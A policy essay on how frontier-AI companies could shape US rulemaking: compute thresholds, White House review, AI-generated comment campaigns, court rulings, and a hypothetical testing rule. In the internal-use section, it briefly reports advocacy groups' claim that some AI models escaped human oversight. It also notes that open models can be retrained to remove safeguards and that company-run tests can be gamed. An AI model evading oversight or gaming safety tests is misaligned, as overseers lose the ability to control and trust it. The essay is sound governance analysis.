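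When a rule depends on a technical boundary that few people can judge, as AI laws often do, exemptions are made through its definitions. California and New York already exempt developers with large models and small revenues from their main requirements. Fast technical progress can also exempt a developer without any change to the rule. Suppose a rule covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year (a hypothetical rate). After two years, a developer could match a model that once took 10^26 operations using only about 1.1 × 10^25, and the rule would not apply. The developer would only have to keep the agency from lowering the threshold.

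Form letters have little direct effect because the law requires agencies to answer significant points, however many people raise them. Stuart Shapiro, a former White House budget official, said in Stat News' *Flood of comments on White House grantmaking overhaul is largely negative* (2026) that comment periods are "not a plebiscite". The same law would apply to an AI rule, and the White House largely ignored the thousands of individuals who wrote about copyright in 2025. But the finding carries over less well to AI because campaigns seem to work by drawing in members of Congress, many of whom already take an interest in AI, and because language models can now turn a form letter into thousands of different letters.

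Dwidar's finding that diverse coalitions do better carries over least well to frontier AI. Those coalitions probably formed around requests that few people opposed, whereas a requirement to hold back a dangerous model has determined, wealthy opponents. Diverse opponents did defeat the ban on state AI laws, but they did so in Congress rather than at an agency, and they had to agree only on what to stop. A company and a safety group that jointly proposed a test would invite the suspicion that they were a "bootleggers and Baptists" alliance, in which the group's moral case serves the company's commercial interest.

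| Finding | Condition that produced it | Does frontier AI meet it? | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business comments move rules | Obscure rules, and an agency that needs companies' facts | The agency would need the facts, but many people would be watching | Partial |
| Industry dominates early private contact | Companies hold the data, and opponents seldom take part early | Yes, though safety groups are better organised than most opponents were | Strong |
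| Lobbyists block rules before a proposal | An agency free not to act, and little publicity | The agency would often be free, but reporters cover AI closely | Partial |
| White House review removes provisions | Officials can change a draft in private | Yes, for rules, but not for emergency orders or single licences | Strong |
| Carve-outs come through definitions | A technical boundary that few people can judge | Yes, and the boundary goes out of date quickly | Strong |
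| Mass comments do little | Identical letters with nothing the agency must answer | The law is the same, but AI can vary the letters, and Congress is interested | Partial |
| Diverse coalitions do better | Requests that unlike groups share and few people oppose | Rarely, on the main safety questions | Weak |

### How frontier AI differs from other regulated industries

OSHA's silica rule applied to hundreds of thousands of workplaces, while the Commerce Department expected its 2024 reporting rule to apply to at most 15 companies. By Olson's logic, this makes AI companies unusually easy to organise. If 15 equal companies shared the gains from a $5 million lobbying campaign, one of them could pay for all of it and still profit if the group gained more than $75 million. With 10,000 equal companies, the group would have to gain more than $50 billion. With so few companies, a definition can also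 single one out without naming it. The small number of companies therefore favours more industry influence, though it also makes it easier for reporters to work out who wanted what.

AI companies' inside knowledge also gives them influence, but more over some rules than others. Once a model is on sale, outside researchers can test it without the developer's help, which nobody could do with the inside of a factory. They can't do this before release. Developers are therefore likely to have the most influence over rules about training, internal use and testing before release, and the least over rules about how a finished product behaves.

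Technical change makes delaying a rule more valuable to its opponents. Silica dust was just as dangerous after OIRA's long review, but an AI rule could be obsolete by the end of one. An agency that knows this may avoid binding rules and rely on guidance or private standards, which it can update without asking for comments. Most of the bargaining would then not appear in a docket. Any concession a company wins will also go out of date, which limits its value. On balance, fast change probably favours those who want less regulation, because no rule is in force during the delay.

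High public attention works against industry, as Carpenter's theory of reputation predicts, at least on questions that people have heard of. But the public seldom pays attention to a rule's detailed provisions. Fan and Yao chose EPA rules that had drawn unusual interest, and still found that commenters had addressed only 684 of the 12,243 proposed obligations, or 5.6%, though their method may have missed some. They conclude that inequality begins before the agency responds to anyone, because people differ in their ability to find, understand and contest the obligations that affect them. Similarly, millions of people may have a view on whether the government should test AI models, but very few outside the companies would read an appendix on how many hours each tester gets.

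The split within the industry also limits what any one company can get on chip exports, open models and licensing, but it gives the public little protection on penalties or legal liability, where the developers share the same interests.

The hardest difference to judge is that the government is also a customer and a national-security partner. It can use contracts and export licences to get a company to accept conditions that no rule requires. But a department that relies on a model to defend its networks won't want a safety rule to delay the next version. None of the studies of private meetings covered defence contractors, the natural comparison. The APA's comment procedure doesn't cover government contracts. A separate law requires public comment on general procurement rules, but not on the terms a department negotiates with one supplier. More of the bargaining therefore happens out of public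 view, and which side does better there probably depends on which needs the other more.

### Legal changes since researchers gathered the data

Most of the data on comments and meetings predate three legal changes, each of which alters where a company's lobbying is most effective.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. Congress can still give an agency discretion over a question, in which case judges check that the agency stayed within its limits. Agencies increasingly draft rules with this in mind, according to *Ryan Mulvey on Loper’s Impact on Rulemaking* (2026) from AFP Foundation, an advocacy group that welcomed the decision.

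Courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of a law, and the debit card cap shows that this change can hurt a regulated industry as well as help it. The appeals court that restored the cap in 2014 accepted the Fed's reading as reasonable. In 2025 a North Dakota judge, who was free to reject that reading, ruled against the Fed and sided with merchants who said it had been too generous to banks. A concession that a company wins from an agency is now less secure if a competitor or a public interest group has the standing and the money to sue.

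*Loper Bright* gives companies more reason to lobby Congress and to sue. Suppose a statute covers any model that poses "a serious risk". A developer could ask a judge to rule that its model doesn't. If the statute added "as determined by the Secretary", the judge would have much less room to disagree with the department. Lobbyists who might once have left such wording for the agency to interpret now have good reason to fight over it while the bill is in committee. *Corner Post v. Board of Governors*, also decided in 2024, gives a business six years to sue from the date a rule first harms it. A start-up that opened in 2032 could challenge a rule from 2028 as late as 2038.

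On 18 February 2025, President Trump ordered independent commissions to send their significant rules to OIRA, as other agencies already did. The order exempts the Fed's monetary policy but not its regulation of banks. It also forbids officials to adopt a reading of the law that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's. A company that loses an argument at the SEC can now try again at the White House before the rule comes out, which makes lobbying late in the process more useful. Researchers may benefit too, because OIRA should log its meetings with outsiders about these rules. The order clearly covers rules that the SEC writes, but it is less clear whether the SEC would have to send OIRA the rules of an AI standards body that it supervised.

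The third change came on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot stop the president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, the Court ruled only on the FTC, but dozens of other commissions have similar protections that now look unlikely to survive. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protections for the Fed's governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission would lack.

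After *Slaughter*, a company that can persuade the president has less need to persuade a commission, since the president can replace commissioners who resist. Lobbying over appointments should also become more worthwhile. Congress could respond with procedural rules, such as the quorum or supermajority requirements that the Congressional Research Service suggests. If a commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, for example, a rule that needed four votes would need one from the minority. But such a requirement would make a strong safety rule harder to pass as well as harder to repeal, so companies that wanted no regulation might welcome it.

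The three main AI bills would put a regulator inside the Commerce Department, where neither the February order nor *Slaughter* would change much. OIRA already reviews that department's rules, and the president could always fire its secretary. The two changes matter more for plans that rely on the SEC, because supervision by an independent commission no longer offers much protection from a White House that companies have already lobbied.

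### Comments that AI writes

There is little evidence so far that AI is flooding agencies with comments in technical proceedings. *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, an AI-written post from the Technology Policy Institute, describes running detection software on all 144 comments in two Federal Communications Commission proceedings. The software classified 131 as entirely human and two as entirely AI-generated. In one satellite company's filing, it found almost no AI-generated text in the opening sections on foreign ownership and financial guarantees, but a lot in the more routine sections that followed. Detection software makes mistakes, and these proceedings attracted mainly companies and organised groups, which can pay people to write.

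AI may matter more in mass campaigns. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air-quality regulator rejected proposed clean-heat rules 7 to 5 after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them, as Canary Media reports. A consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, a company that markets its advocacy software as AI-powered, to generate the comments. The agency grew suspicious and contacted a few of the supposed senders to check that they had agreed to take part, according to Government Technology. We don't know whether the comments changed any votes. Most of the board's members are local elected officials, who have more reason than a federal agency to care about the number of comments, so the case may not predict much about federal rulemaking.

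AI could also help people who can't afford a lawyer. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants drafted comments with and without a language model. Using the model raised the rated quality of comments at every level of education, but it did not help people understand the policy. Wealthy organisations do well partly because they can buy expertise, and AI makes some of that expertise cheap, but it can't supply a company's private data. If everyone's comments become well written, agencies may give even more weight to commenters with facts that nobody else has.

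The models may also nudge people towards milder requests. Spangher and colleagues had several models comment on proposals from 558 rulemakings and compared the results with people's comments. Requests for a modification made up 86% of GPT-5 mini's claims, compared with 44% of people's, and the models' comments rarely opposed a proposal outright. Where a model and a real commenter addressed the same point, most models' positions matched those of government or industry most often and those of labour unions least often. The models were either not told which side to take or given a general role, such as a union member, whereas a campaign group would give much more specific instructions. Newer models may also behave differently.

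A company that wants to delay a rule can use AI to vary the comments it sends. Agencies group similar comments to answer them together, and Brookings warns that more varied comments would strain their tools and slow down rulemaking. If a campaign sends 10,000 copies of one letter, an official can read it once in ten minutes. If AI rewrites it into 10,000 letters that software can't group, reading them all takes 1,667 hours, or about ten months of one person's time. A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have agencies label mass comments and adopt policies on computer-generated ones.

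### Agencies that use AI to read and draft

Agencies could defeat that tactic by using AI themselves, and at least seven federal agencies report using it to help analyse comments. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) describes a tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that judges whether each commenter supports or opposes a rule. The EPA's Denver office has a pilot project that summarises comments and drafts replies, according to National Law Review. But an agency that can't explain how its software reached a conclusion may struggle to show a court that it considered the comments properly, so a company unhappy with the final rule could have a new reason to sue.

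A summary can also lose part of what someone wrote. In *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026) had eight language models summarize 182 real comments and changed only the signer's name and occupation. The summaries preserved less of the original meaning when the signature was a street vendor's than when it was a financial analyst's. Deliberate spelling and grammar mistakes made almost no difference. The researchers couldn't test the agencies' own systems, which may do better or worse. If those systems behave the same way, officials could receive a weaker version of some people's arguments without anyone lobbying for it.

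AI could also shorten the stage at which private contact matters most. The Department of Transportation plans to draft rules with Google's Gemini, which could take a proposal from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days (Undark, 2026). An official said that producing a draft with Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. In the EPA's air-pollution rules, companies had months or years to send data and suggest wording before a proposal came out. With only 30 days, a company that already had a draft rule and a contact in the department would have a large advantage over a group that first had to find out what the department was planning.

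An agency writing rules for frontier AI might summarise public comments with a model made by one of the companies it regulates, a problem the EPA never had with factories. Google, for example, would have an interest in how Gemini summarised a comment calling for stricter rules on Google. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Spangher and colleagues tested whether models treat criticism of their makers differently. An agency could check fairly cheaply by giving the same comments to models from several competing companies and having staff read the originals wherever the summaries differed.

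## How lobbying over a mandatory testing rule could run

Suppose that in June 2027 Congress passes a law requiring safety tests before the release of any AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Commerce Department must write the rule within 18 months, and it may raise or lower the threshold. Most of the lobbying requests in this hypothetical case resemble ones that companies have made in real disputes.

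The department's staff start with a strict draft, and companies ask for changes to each part of it.

| Staff's first draft | Likely request | Who would gain most |
|---|---|---|
| Covers models above 10^26 operations | Raise the threshold to 10^27 | Developers whose largest models fall between the two |
| Applies before wide use inside the company | Exempt models used only inside the company | Labs that use their best models for their own research |
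| Treats open models like others | Lighter duties for open models, or stricter ones | Open developers, or their closed rivals |
| Government staff run the tests | Accept the company's own tests | Large labs with safety teams |
| The department publishes the results | Keep them secret | Developers with poor results |
| Starts six months after the final rule | Start after two years | Developers about to release new models |

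### Drafting and the computing threshold

In autumn 2027, before the public has seen a proposal, a developer asks the agency's staff to set the threshold at 10^27, arguing that 10^26 will soon cover ordinary models.

Legislators use the amount of computing needed to build a model as a trigger because a company can estimate it in advance and outsiders may be able to check it, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains. But computing predicts risk only roughly, so the report advises against using it alone. In the hypothetical law, the amount of computing determines which models must be tested, not whether they pass.

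The table shows how many developers different thresholds would have covered in mid-2025. It uses the largest numerical estimate for each developer in *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

| Threshold (operations) | Developers covered | Developers that the higher threshold drops |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 12 | – |
| 2 × 10^25 | 8 | Nvidia, Inflection, Aramco, Huawei |
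| 3 × 10^25 | 6 | ByteDance, Mistral |
| 10^26 | 2 | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Zhipu |
| 2 × 10^26 | 1 | Anthropic |
| 5 × 10^26 | 0 | xAI |

Even the identity of the two developers above 10^26 is uncertain. Epoch called its estimate for Anthropic's model speculative, with a plausible range from half to twice the threshold, and it had no figures for some of the strongest models from OpenAI and Google. *SB 53 FAQs*, also from 2025, counted two developers above 10^26 but named xAI and OpenAI.

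Training runs have grown since then. The largest that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, so a threshold of 10^27 would cover no known run. But companies rarely publish these figures, and a commentator in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that Anthropic's Mythos 5 probably took about 1.3 × 10^27. If so, the higher threshold would exempt xAI's model but not Anthropic's. Epoch also estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, raising the threshold tenfold would give a developer about 17 months before its largest models crossed it again.

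The request has some merit, because a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, an average of over 55 new ones a year. Suppose the department has 50 testers and each model needs ten of them for eight weeks (invented figures). The department could then test about 32 models a year, and many of those would be well behind the best.

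The department could solve this problem without jumping to 10^27. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, considered a moving threshold that would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would capture 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25, which is lower than the one in the law, but it would rise as models grew. A developer worried about the department's workload could accept this, while one that wanted to exempt its next model probably wouldn't. The alternatives a company rejects can therefore tell outsiders something about its motives. But a company could also reject this one in good faith, since a model doesn't become safer when a rival trains a bigger one.

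Companies can also ask for a second condition based on size. The July 2026 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), since revised, required ongoing outside verification only from developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimated that roughly five companies met both thresholds.

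Changing how the staff count computing could achieve as much as changing the threshold. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for a model's initial training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 is over the threshold, but the model is exempt if the rule counts only initial training. Some very capable models could fall below the threshold this way. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch's estimate that OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's initial training than for GPT-4.5's, although GPT-5 was the better model.

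The July FRONTIER bill counted reinforcement learning. The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act also covered some smaller models derived from large ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). *Beyond Training* (2026) found no existing regime that bases duties on the computing power a model uses while answering questions, although using more can make a model more capable.

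Companies that expect better training methods to reduce their computing needs have a reason to lobby Congress earlier, over who can change the threshold. The July FRONTIER bill let the department raise its thresholds but not lower them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Senate bill that would have the Energy Department test models above 10^26 training operations and would require Congress to approve any new definition.

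An earlier version of California's SB 53 let the state attorney general adjust which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. This is unusually direct evidence that opponents changed a bill, though it doesn't identify them.

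A public log of every meeting, call and document, with a note of what each visitor asked for, is the safeguard that fits this stage. If the department published it within days, a safety group could answer the request for 10^27 before the proposal came out. Researchers have used such logs to study lobbying, but none seem to have tested whether keeping one changes the rule. Wei and colleagues also recommend more transparency, stricter ethics requirements and better access for civil society, but they don't measure the effects.

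### White House review and models used inside the company

The staff keep the threshold at 10^26 and send their draft to OIRA in spring 2028. The draft requires tests before a company gives a new model to more than 100 of its own employees. Several developers ask OIRA to delete that requirement.

They have a reasonable case. Testing every experimental version would slow research, and it would protect few people if the model ran on isolated computers. The law also requires tests before "release", which may not include internal use. But a model can do damage without being sold. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders in September for more examination of models before both internal and external use, because some models had escaped human oversight. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would require tests before both kinds of use.

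An exemption for short experiments on isolated computers would deal with the companies' complaint about research. Exempting every unreleased model would go much further, because it would also cover a model that thousands of employees use with full internet access. An outsider can tell such a model from an isolated experiment by asking how many people use it and what it can connect to.

Suppose OIRA deletes the whole provision, as happened with flavoured e-cigarettes. The public then sees a proposal that doesn't mention internal use. The executive order that governs OIRA's reviews requires agencies, after they publish a proposal or rule, to identify the substantive changes made during review. If the department released the marked-up draft on the same day as the proposal, commenters could object to the deletion while there was still time to reverse it. Whether faster disclosure would discourage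 such deletions is unknown.

### Comments on open models and company-written tests

During the comment period, companies argue about open models. Developers of closed models ask the agency to require monitoring and a shutdown switch for every model. Developers of open models, who may be unable to comply, ask for an exemption.

It makes sense for a rule to treat open and closed models differently where users can do different things with them. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so testers should try this before an open model is released. They might spend $50,000 and a month retraining it (invented figures), then repeat the tests for help with weapons. This would make the tests harder for open models, but for a reason that outsiders can check. An open developer that wants to skip the retraining has a weak case, and so does a closed developer that wants the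 rule to require a shutdown switch as well, unless it can explain what danger would remain after an open model had passed.

Large developers also ask the department to accept their own tests. The developers know their models best and already have the equipment, while a new testing office might need a year to set up its own. That is a good argument for using company tests if the department can rerun them and add others that the company hasn't seen. If the company writes the test, runs it and reports the score, the department can't tell whether a good score means that the model is safe or that the test was easy.

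Volkswagen exploited a predictable emissions test by selling diesel cars with software that recognised the test and cut pollution mainly while the test was running. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported much higher emissions on the road. Engineers at California's air regulator then ran their own tests and kept varying them, and the company admitted the cheating in 2015. This is only one case, but it shows what regulators can find when they have their own testers and can change the test.

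The department would also need enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed federal framework in which companies could release a model if the government didn't finish testing it by a deadline. Under such a rule, a department that could test 32 models a year but received 55 would let 23 through without a completed test. A company could then weaken the rule without changing its text, by lobbying Congress to cut the testing budget. In Laffont and Tirole's model, industry does worse against an agency with its own evidence, but a good comparison of similar agencies with and without testing staff is hard to find.

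### Paying for an opponent

Someone has to read and answer the companies' technical comments, but opening the docket to everyone doesn't ensure that anyone will. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Bridging the Participation Gap* examined 52,715 comments on five climate and energy rules and found a large gap between organisations that take part regularly and individuals, who mostly joined mass campaigns.

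Congress could fund an opponent to industry lobbyists, as 33 states have done in electricity regulation. Their public advocates represent customers before the commissions that set electricity prices. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) measures the advocates' effect and is probably the best evidence on any safeguard against capture.

A commission reviews a utility's prices from time to time and decides what return its shareholders may earn. A consumer advocate has a right to see everything the utility files, can call witnesses and can appeal to the state courts. In 2006 the Illinois utility Commonwealth Edison asked for an 11% return. A consumer advocate hired an expert who used a different method and recommended much less. The commission allowed 10.045%, slightly below the 10.19% its own staff had suggested.

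Fremeth and co-authors studied 1,349 reviews from 1980 to 2007, controlling for interest rates, fuel costs and state politics. Commissions in states with advocates allowed returns about 0.45 percentage points lower than commissions in other states. That was worth $7.9 million a year for the average utility, or 3.7% of its operating income, and would save a household about $6 a year. No household would hire an expert to save $6, so this is the kind of problem Olson described. The average advocate's office had a budget of only $1 million to $2 million in 2009.

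States that create advocates may already be tougher on utilities. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006), in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*, found that state politics had more effect than rising fuel costs on whether a state created an advocate. Fremeth and co-authors dealt with this partly by comparing each state with itself over time. But 16 of the 33 states had created their advocates before the data began, so those comparisons depend on the other 17, most of which created theirs by 1984. The result is good evidence that advocates have influence, but it doesn't prove that the public gained overall, because setting returns too low can discourage utilities from investing in the grid.

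An AI advocate would have a harder job than the electricity advocates, who mostly argue about a few numbers and can see the utility's filings. A testing rule might have hundreds of provisions that depend on confidential results, so the advocate would need engineers, security clearances and access to models, which would cost far more than $2 million a year. Congress could fund the advocate through a compulsory fee on covered developers. Some states fund their advocates through a charge on utility bills, according to City Energy Project's *Consumer Advocates Mini Guide* (2022). Companies would probably respond by recruiting more allies. *Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments* (Fremeth, Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2016) argues that utilities do this when organised opposition grows.

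In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made a more ambitious proposal, which would let a public interest group see everything the regulator sees, join its negotiations with companies, and sue or prosecute on the same terms as the regulator. A company that won over the agency would then still have to deal with the group. Other groups could compete to replace that group, so winning it over might not help the company for long.

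State electricity advocates have some of these rights, so the results from electricity partly support the proposal. The full version still rests on theory and cases, and no one has measured its effect on federal rules. It could also backfire if the group rejected every compromise and delayed useful tests. For an AI rule, companies would certainly lobby over who got the seat.

### Secrecy and delay in the final text

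By autumn 2028 the department has agreed to use company tests if its own staff can rerun them. Companies now concentrate on what the department will publish and when the rule will start.

Some secrecy is easy to justify, because a detailed account of how a model helped a tester design a pathogen could help someone else do it. That reason doesn't apply to whether the model passed, how long the testers had, or whether the company fixed the problem. A company that wants to hide those facts too is probably protecting its reputation.

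California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records laws but requires the state to publish anonymised summaries every year, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). With so few frontier developers, a summary may have to be very vague to keep a company anonymous. The July FRONTIER bill let companies redact their public reports to protect trade secrets and security, but gave outside verifiers the full versions, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The FRONTIER bill's approach seems better, as long as the companies don't control the verifiers.

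Companies also ask for the rule to start after two years instead of six months. A developer that releases three covered models a year could release four or five without the required tests in the extra 18 months. If the largest training runs grew fivefold each year, they would be about 11 times bigger at the end of those 18 months than at the start.

A later date is reasonable if the department hasn't finished its tests or hired enough staff, and a company could then accept a start date six months after the department publishes the tests. A fixed two-year delay would give the president who takes office in January 2029 time to withdraw the rule before anyone had to comply. Companies that promised the White House they would have their own minimum standards by January 2027 would find it hard to argue that they needed until December 2030 to prepare.

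The officials who write these details will be valuable to the companies because they know what each phrase was meant to cover. Federal law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government in a specific case they worked on, but a general rule usually doesn't count as a specific case. Senior officials also can't lobby their old agency for a year after leaving.

Officials may favor future employers before they leave government. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. The evidence that restrictions help is weaker. In *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (2012), Marc Law and Cheryl Long studied state limits on where utility commissioners could work next and found little lasting effect on electricity prices. Dwidar and Thomas found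 that hiring former officials didn't make comments more successful, which suggests that banning them from lobbying would do little at the comment stage.

Strict limits could leave the department short of testers, since many people with the right skills will want to work for an AI company later. A paid year away from any company whose models they had tested might be a fair compromise, but any estimate of its effect on an AI regulator would be a guess.

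### The court challenge

The department issues the final rule in December 2028, with a one-year delay. A developer sues, arguing that reinforcement learning isn't "training" under the law. If Congress didn't define the word, the judge decides its meaning under *Loper Bright*. If the developer wins, a model over the threshold only because of its reinforcement learning will no longer need a test. The developer's own technical papers could be useful evidence against it, because AI companies routinely describe reinforcement learning as part of training.

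A safety group might also sue, to restore the tests for internal use. It would first have to show that leaving them out had caused it a concrete harm, whereas the developer can point to the cost of complying. Electricity advocates avoid much of this problem because state laws give them a right to appeal. Congress could try to give an AI advocate a similar right, though the Constitution limits who can sue in federal court. Fremeth and co-authors measured the overall effect of having an advocate, so their results don't show how much of it comes from the right to appeal.

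Congress could also send every challenge to one court. That would stop companies from suing in several courts and winning by succeeding in just one, as business groups did with the fiduciary rule. The July FRONTIER bill took this approach for emergency orders, which only the federal courts in Washington could review. But choosing the court would also mean choosing the judges, so companies and safety groups would both lobby over the choice.
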